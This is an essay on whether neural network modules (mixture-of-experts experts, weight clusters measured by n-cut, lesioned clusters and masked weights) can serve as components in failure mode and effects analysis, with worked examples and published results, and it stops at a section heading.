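# Neural network modules as component boundaries for failure mode and effects analysis

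## What FMEA requires of a component

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how each part of a system could fail and how that would affect the rest, preferably while the system is still being designed. The US military developed it in the 1940s, according to *FMEA*, a guide from the American Society for Quality (ASQ). Ford introduced it to the car industry in the mid-1970s, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* from CSIRO, the Australian science agency, which already recommends the method for AI risks. The analyst goes through a list of parts, writes down what each one is for, and asks how it might fail to do that.

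A trained neural network comes with no list of parts. Engineers choose its overall structure, and an automatic procedure then sets the numbers inside it, of which there can be billions. No one assigns a function to any of these numbers. Researchers find groups of units that seem to belong together, which they call modules, and engineers also build networks with some divisions already in place. Whether an analyst could treat any of these modules as a part depends on what FMEA requires of a part, which is easiest to see with an ordinary mechanical item.

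### One row of a worksheet

A car's brake pump turns the push of the driver's foot into pressure in the brake fluid. An analyst might write this row for it (the figures are invented):

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Brake pump |
| Function | Deliver at least 80 bar to the brake lines when the driver presses the pedal fully |
| Failure mode | Pressure stays below 80 bar |
| Cause | Piston seal leaks |
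| Effect | Brake pads grip weakly; the car takes longer to stop |
| Severity | 9 |
| Occurrence | 3 |
| Detection | 4 |

Every line below the second depends on it. ASQ advises analysts to name a function with a verb and a noun, and to add detail until each failure mode shows a loss of that function. Here the verb and noun are "deliver pressure", and the detail is 80 bar. Without that figure, an analyst could not tell whether 60 bar is a failure or just a low reading. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the classic military standard, requires the contractor to define failure through performance criteria and allowable limits, and to record these ground rules, as far as possible, before the analysis starts.

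The failure mode is then roughly the negation of the function. To keep analysts from stopping at the most obvious negation, the Department of Defense provides a checklist: premature operation, failure to start on time, intermittent operation, failure to stop on time, loss of output, and degraded output. For example, a pump that holds the brakes on after the driver releases the pedal has failed to stop on time, even though it delivers the required 80 bar.

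Whether an event counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level the analyst is working at. The leaking seal is a cause in the pump's row, but in a separate worksheet for the pump's parts, the leak is the seal's failure mode and low pressure at the outlet is its effect. Under the military standard, when a replaceable module performs a function, the analyst gives it its own worksheet, as if it were a whole system, and carries the failures at its inputs and outputs up to the worksheet above. The analyst also traces each failure's effects from the item itself to the next level and on to the whole vehicle. The analyst generally treats each failure as the only one in the system, except for backups and failures that nobody would notice.

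The three ratings usually run from 1 to 10. A severity of 10 means the failure is catastrophic, and an occurrence of 10 means it is inevitable. A detection rating of 10 means the existing checks are certain to miss the problem, according to Quality Magazine. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number, here 9 × 3 × 4 = 108, which teams have traditionally used to decide what to fix first.

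The product of the three ratings can mislead. Quality Digest (2020) compares two failure modes that both score 240, one rated 10, 8 and 3 for severity, occurrence and detection, and the other 3, 8 and 10. The first can kill a customer, while the second can at most annoy one. AIAG (2019), the American car industry's standards group, and its German counterpart have therefore replaced the product with an "action priority" of high, medium or low, which analysts read from a table that gives severity the most weight. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center still uses the product, with ratings from 1 to 5 (Lindsey, 2024, *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment*).

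### FMEA by part and FMEA by function

An FMEA cannot start without something to put in the item column. In the seven steps that VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lays out for the German car industry, the team describes the system's structure and then its functions before considering failures.

Analysts have some choice about what counts as an item, though. They can work by part, listing the physical pieces and asking how each can go wrong, or by function, listing what the system has to do and asking how each of those things might not happen, whichever pieces are responsible. *FMEA Types*, a guide from the software maker PTC, gives the example of a capacitor. The functional failure is that it does not regulate the voltage, while the part failures are that it breaks the circuit or shorts it.

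The Department of Defense recommends working by function when analysts cannot uniquely identify the hardware items, or when the system is too complex to analyze from its parts up. That describes a neural network fairly well. For a chatbot, an analyst can write "refuse requests for help with poisons" in the function column and "does not refuse" next to it. But the cause column then stays empty or holds something like "inadequate training", and the analyst has nothing inside the network to inspect, repair or back up. A usable set of modules would let the analyst record more specific causes and would provide parts to work on.

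A network is software rather than hardware, but this is a smaller obstacle to FMEA than it seems. The 1980 standard excludes software, but NASA has since adapted the same procedure by replacing the hardware components with software components. According to NASA's guide, software "doesn't wear out and break"; it either works or was already broken without anyone knowing. A network's weights do not wear out either, so an occurrence rating for a network would have to measure how often it receives inputs that trigger the fault. The harder problem is that, unlike a network, an ordinary program consists of components that programmers wrote for a purpose.

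### Neurons, layers and experts

A neural network is a long calculation made of small repeated units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total after a simple adjustment, such as turning negative totals into zero. Neurons sit in layers, and later layers work on what earlier ones produce. The weights start random. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a language model, the desired output is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in some text. After enough repetitions the network predicts well, although no one has assigned a function to any neuron.

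Most of today's language models are transformers, whose layers are connected through the residual stream, a long list of numbers for each token that runs through the whole network. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward network works on each token separately. Each layer takes the current list as input and adds its own output to it, so that x becomes x + f(x). A late layer therefore receives the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. This matters for drawing boundaries because an early layer is, in effect, connected directly to every later layer, whereas a brake pump connects only to a pedal rod and a few pipes.

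A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, train a model with 128 experts, of which 8 work on any given token. A small learned map, the router, makes the choice in three steps:

1. It computes a score for each expert from the token's current list of numbers, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.
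2. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the others.
3. It multiplies each chosen expert's output by that expert's probability and adds up the results.

If the layer has four experts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k = 2, its output is 0.5 × E₁(x) + 0.3 × E₂(x). Some designs rescale the two probabilities first. Some designs, including Wang and colleagues' model, also have a shared expert that processes every token regardless of the router.

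Without intervention, models tend to "collapse to using only a few experts" (*RouterInterp*, 2026), and the rest hardly learn anything. Designers counter this with load balancing, usually by adding a penalty to the training error. In *Sticky Routing* (2026), the penalty is N × Σ fᵢpᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is expert i's share of the routing choices and pᵢ is its average probability. If the router in the example uses all four experts evenly, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If it sends every token to the same two experts with equal probability, the penalty is 4 × 2 × (½ × ½) = 2, and training pushes it back towards even use.

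The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a different method, used mainly on its own but with a small penalty added. The layer adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score when it picks experts, and leaves the bias out when it weights their outputs. With either method, routing depends partly on load balancing, so an expert may receive a token because it suits the token or because it has been receiving too few tokens.

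### Structural and functional modules

Researchers use "module" in two senses that need not coincide. A structural module is a group of neurons connected more strongly to one another than to the rest of the network, and researchers can look for one using only the weights. A functional module is a group of neurons or weights that performs an identifiable sub-task. Finding one requires running the network to see what the group does, or what the network can no longer do when the group is removed.

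In the brake pump, the structural and functional boundaries match because an engineer designed the housing around the pump's job. Nobody designs the groups of neurons that form during training this way, so a tightly connected group might do parts of several jobs, and one job might depend on neurons in every layer. Experts in a mixture-of-experts model are an intermediate case. Their designers set the structural boundaries, since no weight directly connects the neurons of one expert to those of another in the same layer, but this doesn't establish whether each expert does a single recognizable job.

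### Five tests for a boundary

A group of neurons would have to pass five tests for an analyst to fill in a worksheet row about it. The tests follow from what the worksheet's columns require, not from a published standard, and someone else might reasonably divide them up differently.

There should be little interaction across a component's boundary, a requirement that comes from the item and effect columns. The Department of Defense requires a diagram that shows and labels all of an item's inputs and outputs, because analysts trace the effects of a failure through them. A component needs some connections to be useful, but they have to be few enough to list, or the unlisted ones weak enough to ignore. Otherwise a failure spreads along routes missing from the diagram, and analysts have to guess at its effects. NASA notes that, even in ordinary software, some researchers trace more problems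 to interfaces than to any other aspect of development. The residual stream makes this requirement hard to meet fully because every layer shares it.

The second test is whether someone can state the module's function precisely enough that two analysts, looking at the same output, would agree on whether the module had done its job. "Helps to predict the next token" is too vague, because it is true of nearly everything in a language model. A list of what activates a neuron, such as commas, legal Latin and the ends of telephone numbers, is also inadequate. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic.

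Removing the module should also cause a specific loss. Researchers can test this by switching off a group of neurons, which they call a lesion, and checking what the network can no longer do. If every lesion makes the network slightly worse at everything, the effect column has the same entry in every row, and dividing the network into parts hasn't helped the analyst. If a lesion has no effect, another group may have taken over, a form of redundancy that the military worksheet has a column for. Switching a group off also imitates only one item on the military checklist, loss of output. It doesn't show what happens when a module is active at the wrong moment, which could easily be the worse failure in a language model.

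A component's function should stay the same across inputs, training runs and later training. The military worksheet has a column for the operating mode in which a failure occurs, so a part may do different things in different modes, provided the analyst can list the modes. If a module's role changes with the input in ways nobody can list, its row becomes wrong while the system is running. Consistency across training runs matters for the occurrence rating, which ideally rests on failure data from tests of the same equipment or, failing that, of similar items. If engineers train one design twice from different random weights, and a given expert handles arithmetic in the first network and French in the second, its failure record from the first network doesn't help the analyst rate it in the second. An analyst could work around this by writing a worksheet for a single set of weights. Later training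 is a harder problem, because developers often go on training a finished model. Quality Digest treats any change to a process as grounds for reassessing its FMEA, so a module whose function changes whenever the weights change needs a new row each time.

Finally, a component should have a designed function, meaning one assigned before anyone builds or trains it. A discovered function is a role that researchers attribute to part of a network afterwards, based on observing it or intervening on it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts ordinary components, which have written functional specifications, with learned ones, whose specification is a set of training examples and is always incomplete. A module inside a network usually has even less of a specification, because the examples specify only what the whole network should output.

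A component's function has to be assigned before its behaviour is observed, because the behaviour alone can't distinguish a failure from a wrong description of the function. Someone who measures 40 bar at the outlet of an unlabelled brake pump can't tell from the pressure whether it is a healthy 40-bar pump or a broken 80-bar one. Similarly, if a group of neurons that researchers had labelled "French" turns out to be active on Portuguese, the group may have malfunctioned, or the label may have been wrong from the start. The network's output might be unwelcome in either case, but that doesn't mean a part has failed, since no part had the job of preventing that output.

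Standard MoE models have the same difficulty, even though they are divided into experts. The training objective that Wang and colleagues describe for them consists of the prediction error, a load-balancing penalty and a term that restrains the router's scores, none of which distinguishes one routed expert from another. If an analyst filled in the function column from the design alone, every routed expert would get the same entry: reduce the prediction error and take a fair share of the tokens.

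An engineer could partly make up for the lack of a specified function by adopting a discovered function as a requirement. For example, the requirement could be that a certain group must be active on at least 99% of French sentences in every later version of the model. Engineers do much the same with old machines whose drawings are lost. Any departure from the requirement then counts as a failure because the engineer has defined it as one. However, setting the requirement doesn't show that the group was working properly when it was measured, and further training will preserve the group's role only if the requirement is built into the training.

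## Measuring clusters in the weights of trained networks

Of the five requirements, limited interaction across a component's boundary is the easiest to measure, because it requires only the network's weights. Once a boundary is chosen, the connection weight inside it can be added up and compared with the weight that crosses it. Choosing the boundary is harder, because a network with a thousand neurons has too many possible divisions to check them all. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues used an algorithm to search for a good division of image classifiers, then scored the result. They had first described the method in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020).

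### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and here each line has a strength. The simplest network to represent as a graph is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Each neuron, input pixel and output becomes a point. The strength of a line is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so −3 counts the same as 3. The graph leaves out the biases (constants that neurons add to their totals) and any neuron that has lost all its connections.

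Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small filters across an image, reusing the same weights at every position. Filan and colleagues treat each channel, the map that one filter produces, as a point. The weight of the line between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the network weights in the filter slice that connects them. They leave out the input image and the final fully connected layers.

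Such a graph ignores how active each neuron is, so a heavy connection from a neuron that almost never switches on counts in full. The graph also depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't affect what the network computes. For example, if a neuron uses a ReLU activation, which sets negative totals to zero, then doubling its bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But it changes the graph, so the list of components to analyze could change too. Filan and colleagues correct for this scaling when they train networks to be clusterable, though their basic definition uses an MLP's weights without adjustment.

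### Scoring a division by its n-cut

The score is the normalized cut, or n-cut. For each cluster, it divides the weight leaving the cluster by the total weight attached to the cluster's neurons, and then adds up the results:

n-cut = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest) / vol(Xₖ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the lines between cluster i and the rest of the network. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the line strengths at each neuron in the cluster, so a line inside the cluster counts twice, once at each end.

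Take two input neurons, A and B, and two output neurons, C and D, with these weights:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 |

The natural division pairs A with C and B with D. The strengths of each neuron's connections total 6, so each pair has a volume of 12. Two connections of strength 1 leave each pair, so the n-cut is 2/12 + 2/12 = 0.33.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves it, here 0.33 / 2, or 17%. Filan and colleagues describe this share as the probability that a connection leads outside its cluster, when the cluster is chosen at random and the connection is chosen with probability proportional to its strength. The share is easier to interpret than the raw n-cut. It is also safer to quote, because *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines n-cut with an extra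 factor of one half.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally infeasible for a network of any size, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem:

1. Write the line strengths as a matrix A, and put each neuron's total in a diagonal matrix D.
2. Compute D⁻¹(D − A), the normalized Laplacian.
3. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a list with one number per neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.
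4. Treat each neuron's k numbers as coordinates, and group the neurons that lie close together.

In the four-neuron network, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives every neuron the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue gives +1 to A and C and −1 to B and D, which recovers the natural pairs.

### Comparing a network with its own shuffled weights

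A network with a few large weights and many tiny ones might have a fairly low n-cut however those weights are arranged, so a low n-cut doesn't necessarily mean that training has arranged the weights into groups. Filan and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute clusterability, which is a low n-cut, from relative clusterability, which is a lower n-cut than the same weights give in a random order. To measure relative clusterability, they shuffle the weights within each layer, rerun the whole procedure, and repeat this 50 times.

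If a shuffle of the small example moves both 5s to neuron A, the weights become:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 |

The best two-way division now separates B from the other three neurons. All of B's weight crosses the boundary (2/2), as does 2 of the other neurons' total weight of 22, so the n-cut is 1.09. Only the positions of the weights have changed, so the difference between 0.33 and 1.09 is due entirely to their arrangement. The difference means little in a network this small, because two of the six possible arrangements score 0.33. With tens of thousands of weights, a random arrangement is much less likely to match the original score.

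### Scores of trained image classifiers

The main experiments use MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After ordinary training, Filan and colleagues prune the networks by training them further while gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero. They chose pruning because biological systems may be modular due to pressure to keep connections few. They also train some networks with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training to keep the network from relying on any one of them.

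The table shows average n-cuts for 12 clusters and, in brackets, the share of weight leaving a cluster. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs, and ImageNet is a much larger collection. VGG, ResNet and Inception are families of CNN.

| Network | Trained | Shuffled | Beat all its shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 10.02 (84%) | 10.17 (85%) | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, dropout | 9.97 (83%) | 10.30 (86%) | 5 of 5 |
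| MLP, pruned | 8.88 (74%) | 9.18 (77%) | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, pruned, dropout | 8.35 (70%) | 9.25 (77%) | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 10.69 (89%) | 10.67 (89%) | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, pruned | 10.46 (87%) | 10.03 (84%) | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, pruned, dropout | 10.27 (86%) | 10.07 (84%) | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 (68%) | 3.60 (30%) | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, dropout | 6.34 (53%) | 7.98 (66%) | 5 of 5 |
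| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 (65%) | 8.21 (68%) | see below |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 6.32 (53%) | 6.38 (53%) | see below |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 (34%) | 4.19 (35%) | see below |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 (24%) | 2.94 (24%) | see below |

Before training, the MLPs have n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so about 86% of a cluster's connection weight leaves it. For twelve equal clusters chosen at random, the share would be 11/12, or 92%. The algorithm therefore lowers the share by a few points just by finding chance patterns in random weights, and ordinary training lowers it by only two or three more. Pruning makes the largest difference in the MLPs, and adding dropout lowers the share further. Even with both, 70% of an average cluster's connection weight leaves it, which is far from the limited interaction that a worksheet row needs.

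Dropout strengthened clustering in the MLPs, although *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* points out that it ought to weaken clusters by pushing neurons to spread their weight over many inputs in case some vanish. Dropout also appears to be essential in the CIFAR-10 VGGs, where the pruned networks were more clusterable than their shuffles only when trained with it. In the small CNNs, neither pruning nor dropout produced reliable relative clusterability, and the pruned networks were less clusterable than their shuffles. An analyst would therefore have to know how a network was trained before expecting to find clusters in it.

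Image difficulty also seems to matter. The 2020 experiments used four clusters and 320 shuffles. Of ten pruned MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout, only one was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles. The paper describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

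#### When a low n-cut is misleading

The pruned VGGs trained without dropout have an n-cut of 8.13, while copies with randomly shuffled weights average 3.60. Taken at face value, these figures imply that shuffling the weights made the networks easier to divide into clusters. Pruned MLPs trained with an L₁ penalty, which pushes many weights close to zero, show the same pattern, with an n-cut of 10.06 for the trained networks and 2.72 for the shuffled copies.

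The likely reason is that n-cut counts every cluster equally, regardless of size. If a shuffle leaves a few neurons connected to one another and to almost nothing else, they form a nearly perfect cluster and lower the score, even though most of the network is no more clustered than before. Filan and colleagues also found this problem in some trained MLPs. These had been trained with an L₂ penalty, on the squares of the weights, and had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had separated from the rest. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero. This was reasonable, but the published averages for L₂ therefore leave out some of the networks the method produced.

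Depth can also produce a low n-cut. When Filan and colleagues divided their pruned MLPs into only two clusters, the n-cuts were 0.31 to 0.33, so about 16% of the weight crossed the boundary, yet none of the 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Their only explanation is a suggestion that their results hold when the number of clusters is not too small. A plausible explanation is that the algorithm cut the network in half between two layers. An MLP with four hidden layers has five weight matrices. If all five were equally heavy, a cut through the middle one would leave each half with two whole matrices, counted twice, and one severed matrix, counted once, so 1/5 of the weight would cross. Shuffling within layers doesn't change each layer's total weight, so the shuffled copies would have equally low n-cuts. Such a division wouldn't help an analyst, because the architecture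 diagram already shows the layers.

Something similar probably explains the low scores of the deepest ImageNet networks. A ResNet-50 cluster loses only 34% of its weight, but a cluster in a copy with randomly ordered weights loses the same share to within half a percentage point. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's score to its architecture, which has parallel branches built in.

#### Clusters without a task

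To test whether clusters come from learning or just from running the training procedure, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks' accuracy stayed at chance. Before pruning, their n-cuts were about 10.3, no lower than at the start of training. After pruning, none of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Training for a thousand passes through the data did not change these results.

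With only 3,000 noise images, networks without dropout memorized every label, and all ten clustered better than their shuffled versions. Their average n-cut after pruning was 8.75, slightly lower than the 8.88 of networks trained on real digits. Learning therefore does create clusters, but it is hard to imagine what functions they could have when the task is only to remember which label goes with which noise image. An analyst who found equally good clusters in a useful network could not infer from the score that each cluster had a function worth recording.

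To separate the effects of pruning from those of the remaining weights, Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the non-zero weights, keeping the pattern of connections fixed. These networks were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, so pruning had removed connections in a pattern that increased clusterability. The trained networks were more clusterable still, so the sizes of the remaining weights also mattered.

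### A measure of entanglement within one layer

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, adapted the clustering method but scored it differently. They take a single weight matrix, divide its input neurons and its output neurons into k matching clusters, and compute

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

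A score of 1 means that the clusters do not interact at all. With equal-sized clusters and no structure, the expected score is 1/k.

For the four-neuron network, the natural pairing gives (25 + 25) / 52 = 0.96. When both 5s belong to A, the same pairing gives (25 + 1) / 52 = 0.5, which is chance level. C can make a division look cleaner than n-cut does because squaring makes the large weights dominate. Measured by absolute weight, the natural pairing keeps only 10/12, or 83%, inside its clusters.

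Golechha and colleagues found C = 0.6 for two clusters in a network trained on CIFAR-10, where chance is 0.5. About 40% of the squared weight therefore still crosses between the clusters, even though the algorithm made them as separate as it could. Clustering by gradients, which assumes that weights that change together during training belong together, did somewhat better than clustering by the weights themselves, but the clusters stayed "highly enmeshed".

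This seems to contradict Filan and colleagues, who report that all six of their ImageNet networks were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. Both findings can be true because a network can be consistently more clusterable than its shuffles by only a small margin. ResNet-34, for example, has an n-cut of 6.318, while its shuffled copies average 6.375 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The trained network is therefore dozens of standard deviations below its shuffles, too far to be explained by chance. But on average, 52.7% of the weight leaves a cluster in the trained network, compared with 53.1% in the shuffled ones. Training has made the clusters less entangled, but by too little to matter in practice.

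The absolute figure is the relevant one for failure analysis, because a failure spreads along the connections a network has, whether or not a shuffled network would have slightly more of them. The relative figure helps check that a cluster reflects something the network learned. A C of 0.6 has no exact equivalent in n-cut, because one research group measured the absolute weights of a whole network and the other measured the squared weights of a single matrix.

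### Weight clusters in language models

Filan and colleagues limited themselves to image classification, and evidence on language models is more recent and rather thin. Golechha and colleagues measured Pythia-70m, a very small research model, before any further training of their own:

| Clusters | C | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
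| 8 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

With four or more clusters, the division is no better than a random one. Some scores fall just below chance, which is possible because the algorithm does not maximize C directly. Another clustering method might do better, but these figures give an analyst no reason to expect the weight matrices of an ordinary language model to already be divided into distinct components.

A single matrix also misses most of the connections in a transformer, which run through the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, handles this by comparing what one component writes to the stream with what a later component reads from it. If W is the matrix through which the first writes and R the matrix through which the second reads, the coupling between them is

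C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This C runs from 0 to 1 and is a different quantity from Golechha and colleagues' score. For two components with randomly oriented weights, C² averages 1/d, where d is the length of the stream's list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2).

Wang applied this to seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, mainly looking at attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. At initialization, only 4 to 6% of head pairs had coupling more than two standard deviations from chance. After training, 70 to 89% did, depending on the model. Many of these pairs were less coupled than chance would predict, because one head writes where the other hardly reads. In GPT-2, 65% of pairs were below chance in the channel that carries the content a head passes on. A component boundary needs this kind of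 separation, but the separated heads do not necessarily fall into neat groups.

To look for groups, Wang kept only the most strongly coupled pairs of heads in GPT-2, which left 133 of the 144 heads joined by 717 links. A community-detection algorithm divided these heads into five groups of 19 to 38. The division had a modularity of 0.283, and ten runs gave values from 0.264 to 0.285. Modularity is the share of link weight inside groups minus the share expected from how well connected each head is, so zero means no more grouping than expected.

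GPT-2's modularity score of 0.283 is weak evidence of separable parts, because an algorithm that searches for groups will find some even in a random graph. By the usual approximations, a random graph with 133 points and 717 links would reach a modularity of about 0.27 or 0.28, though this estimate ignores the fact that some of GPT-2's links count double or triple. The contents of the groups are more encouraging. GPT-2's five induction heads, which let it copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, all fell into the same group in every run. Every group covers at least eight of the twelve layers, so the grouping does not simply follow depth.

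Individual neurons have some strong direct connections too. GPT-2 has about 623 million pairs in which one neuron could feed another in a later layer. In 140,927 of them, the direction the earlier neuron writes and the direction the later one reads overlap with a cosine of at least 0.2, whereas chance would give 14 such pairs. These strong pairs are only about one in 4,400, and most of the rest are close to chance. A program could list the strong connections for an interface diagram. It is less clear whether an analyst could safely ignore the hundreds of millions of weak ones, because small contributions to the residual stream can add up.

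Other recent work on language models groups components by what they do while the model is running. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han et al., 2026) computes connection strengths from the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, but groups attention heads into communities by which heads are active on the same tokens. In that model, sets of four heads share some of their weights by design. On average, 79.5% of the heads in a set landed in the same community, compared with 68.5% when heads were shuffled within layers, so the method partly recovers a division made by the model's designers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel et al., 2026) uses ten million prompts to group the same model's neurons by which ones influence its predictions together.

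## Removing clusters and masking weights to find their functions

An n-cut doesn't show what a group of neurons does. To learn that, researchers have to interfere with a working network. They can remove a group and see what the network can no longer do. This method starts with a boundary but may never identify a function. Researchers can also choose a function, such as addition, and search for the weights that the network needs to perform it. That makes the function column easy to fill in, but the weights may be scattered across the whole network.

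### Removing clusters from image classifiers

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues ran spectral clustering on image classifiers and then split each cluster by layer, because different layers tend to represent different things. They removed one piece at a time by setting every weight into or out of its neurons to zero. Removing any neurons usually does some damage, so they compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

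A group's importance is the accuracy the network loses when the group is removed. To see whether the damage is specific, the paper also measures the accuracy lost on each class of image and subtracts the smallest loss from the largest. Removing a group that recognized only dogs would greatly reduce accuracy on dogs but leave accuracy on ships unchanged, so the range would be wide. In another test, which involves no removal, a program adjusts an image until it activates the group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite all the neurons, they probably respond to related features. The paper treats both the range and the image test as measures of coherence.

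It summarizes the results with a Fisher statistic, which uses only ranks, and an effect measure, which uses the size of the scores. For the Fisher statistic, it ranks each piece against its 19 random controls. First place among the 20 gets p = 0.025, second place gets 0.075, and so on up to 0.975 for last place. The statistic is the average of −ln p over all the pieces. First place contributes 3.69 and last place 0.03, and pieces no different from random groups would average 0.98. The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a piece's score and μ is the average score of its random groups. It equals 1 when there is no difference.

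The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can disagree. Suppose removing a random group lowers accuracy by 2 points on average. Removing one cluster lowers it by 3 points and ranks first, while removing another has no effect and ranks last. The Fisher statistic is (3.69 + 0.03)/2 = 1.86, far above chance, but the effect measure is (1.2 + 0)/2 = 0.6, well below it. An analyst could use the Fisher statistic to decide whether a set of clusters is worth searching, and the effect measure to judge whether a typical cluster in it should get a row.

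The table shows results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network, with the effect measure in brackets.

| Network | Importance | Coherence (classes) | Coherence (image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 (1.123) | 0.91 (0.701) | 1.32 (1.003) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (0.682) | 2.12 (0.407) | 1.46 (0.871) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (1.205) | 0.49 (0.790) | 1.72 (1.043) |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 (0.926) | 1.13 (0.957) | not measured |

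VGG-16's effect of 1.205 means that removing a cluster reduces accuracy about one and a half times as much as removing a random group. The range of these losses across classes is narrower than for random groups. The clusters clearly matter, but apparently not because each one handles particular classes. They could have other functions, such as detecting edges, that serve every class, and the image test does suggest some common feature. The experiments don't identify that feature, and Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "not designed to identify the sub-task performed by a group of neurons".

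For such a piece, an analyst could fill in the item column, enter "accuracy falls across many classes" under effect, and perhaps assign a severity rating. The function column and most of the failure mode entries would stay empty.

In ResNet18, the average piece was slightly less important than a random group, although the clustering found more pieces of high importance than chance would. The CIFAR-10 network is a more extreme case, with some unusually class-specific pieces but a typical piece that is much less class-specific than a random group. The method is therefore better for finding a few interesting groups than for producing a complete parts list, and the paper recommends it for screening.

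Duplicate neurons could explain some of the clusters' importance. Clustering tends to group neurons with similar weights, and removing every copy of one neuron does more harm than removing one copy each of several different neurons. Hod and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. They also clustered neurons by how closely their activity was correlated, which should group more duplicates together, and those clusters were not reliably more important.

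### Searching for the weights behind a function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked from function to structure. They looked for individual weights, because two functions can pass through the same neuron while using different weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the network on its full task, then freeze the weights.
2. Give each weight an on-off switch. The probability that it is on is 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), where l is an adjustable number, and starts at 0.9.
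3. Run the network on examples of one function only, setting the switches at random according to their probabilities, and adjust each l to reduce the error. A penalty on the sum of the l values pushes a switch towards off unless the function needs that weight.
4. Keep the weights whose probability ends above 0.5.

The resulting mask either keeps or removes each weight. It doesn't rescale weights, because rescaling might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. Running the network with only the kept weights tests whether they are sufficient for the function, and inverting the mask to remove only those weights tests whether they are necessary.

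Csordás and colleagues asked whether networks use different weights for different functions (specialization) and the same weights whenever a function recurs (reuse). To test specialization, they trained two networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. One was a feedforward network and the other was an LSTM, which works in steps and carries a memory from one to the next. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

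| Weights present | Feedforward: add | Feedforward: multiply | LSTM: add | LSTM: multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition mask only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| All except addition mask | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication mask only | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| All except multiplication mask | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

With only the weights kept by one mask, the network performs that mask's operation perfectly and the other hardly ever. Inverting the masks removes those weights instead, and shows that the operations are not cleanly separated. In the LSTM, removing the weights for either operation destroys both, so an analyst who listed an "adder" as a component would have to include the loss of multiplication among its failure effects. The feedforward network still multiplies fairly well without its addition weights, but it does not add well without its multiplication weights.

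The two networks also fail differently when they have only their addition weights and are given a multiplication problem. The feedforward network adds the numbers, whereas the LSTM tends to produce a number that is neither the sum nor the product. A worksheet for one network would therefore list the wrong failure mode for the other, even though both had the same task and lost the same function.

#### Two adders for one operation

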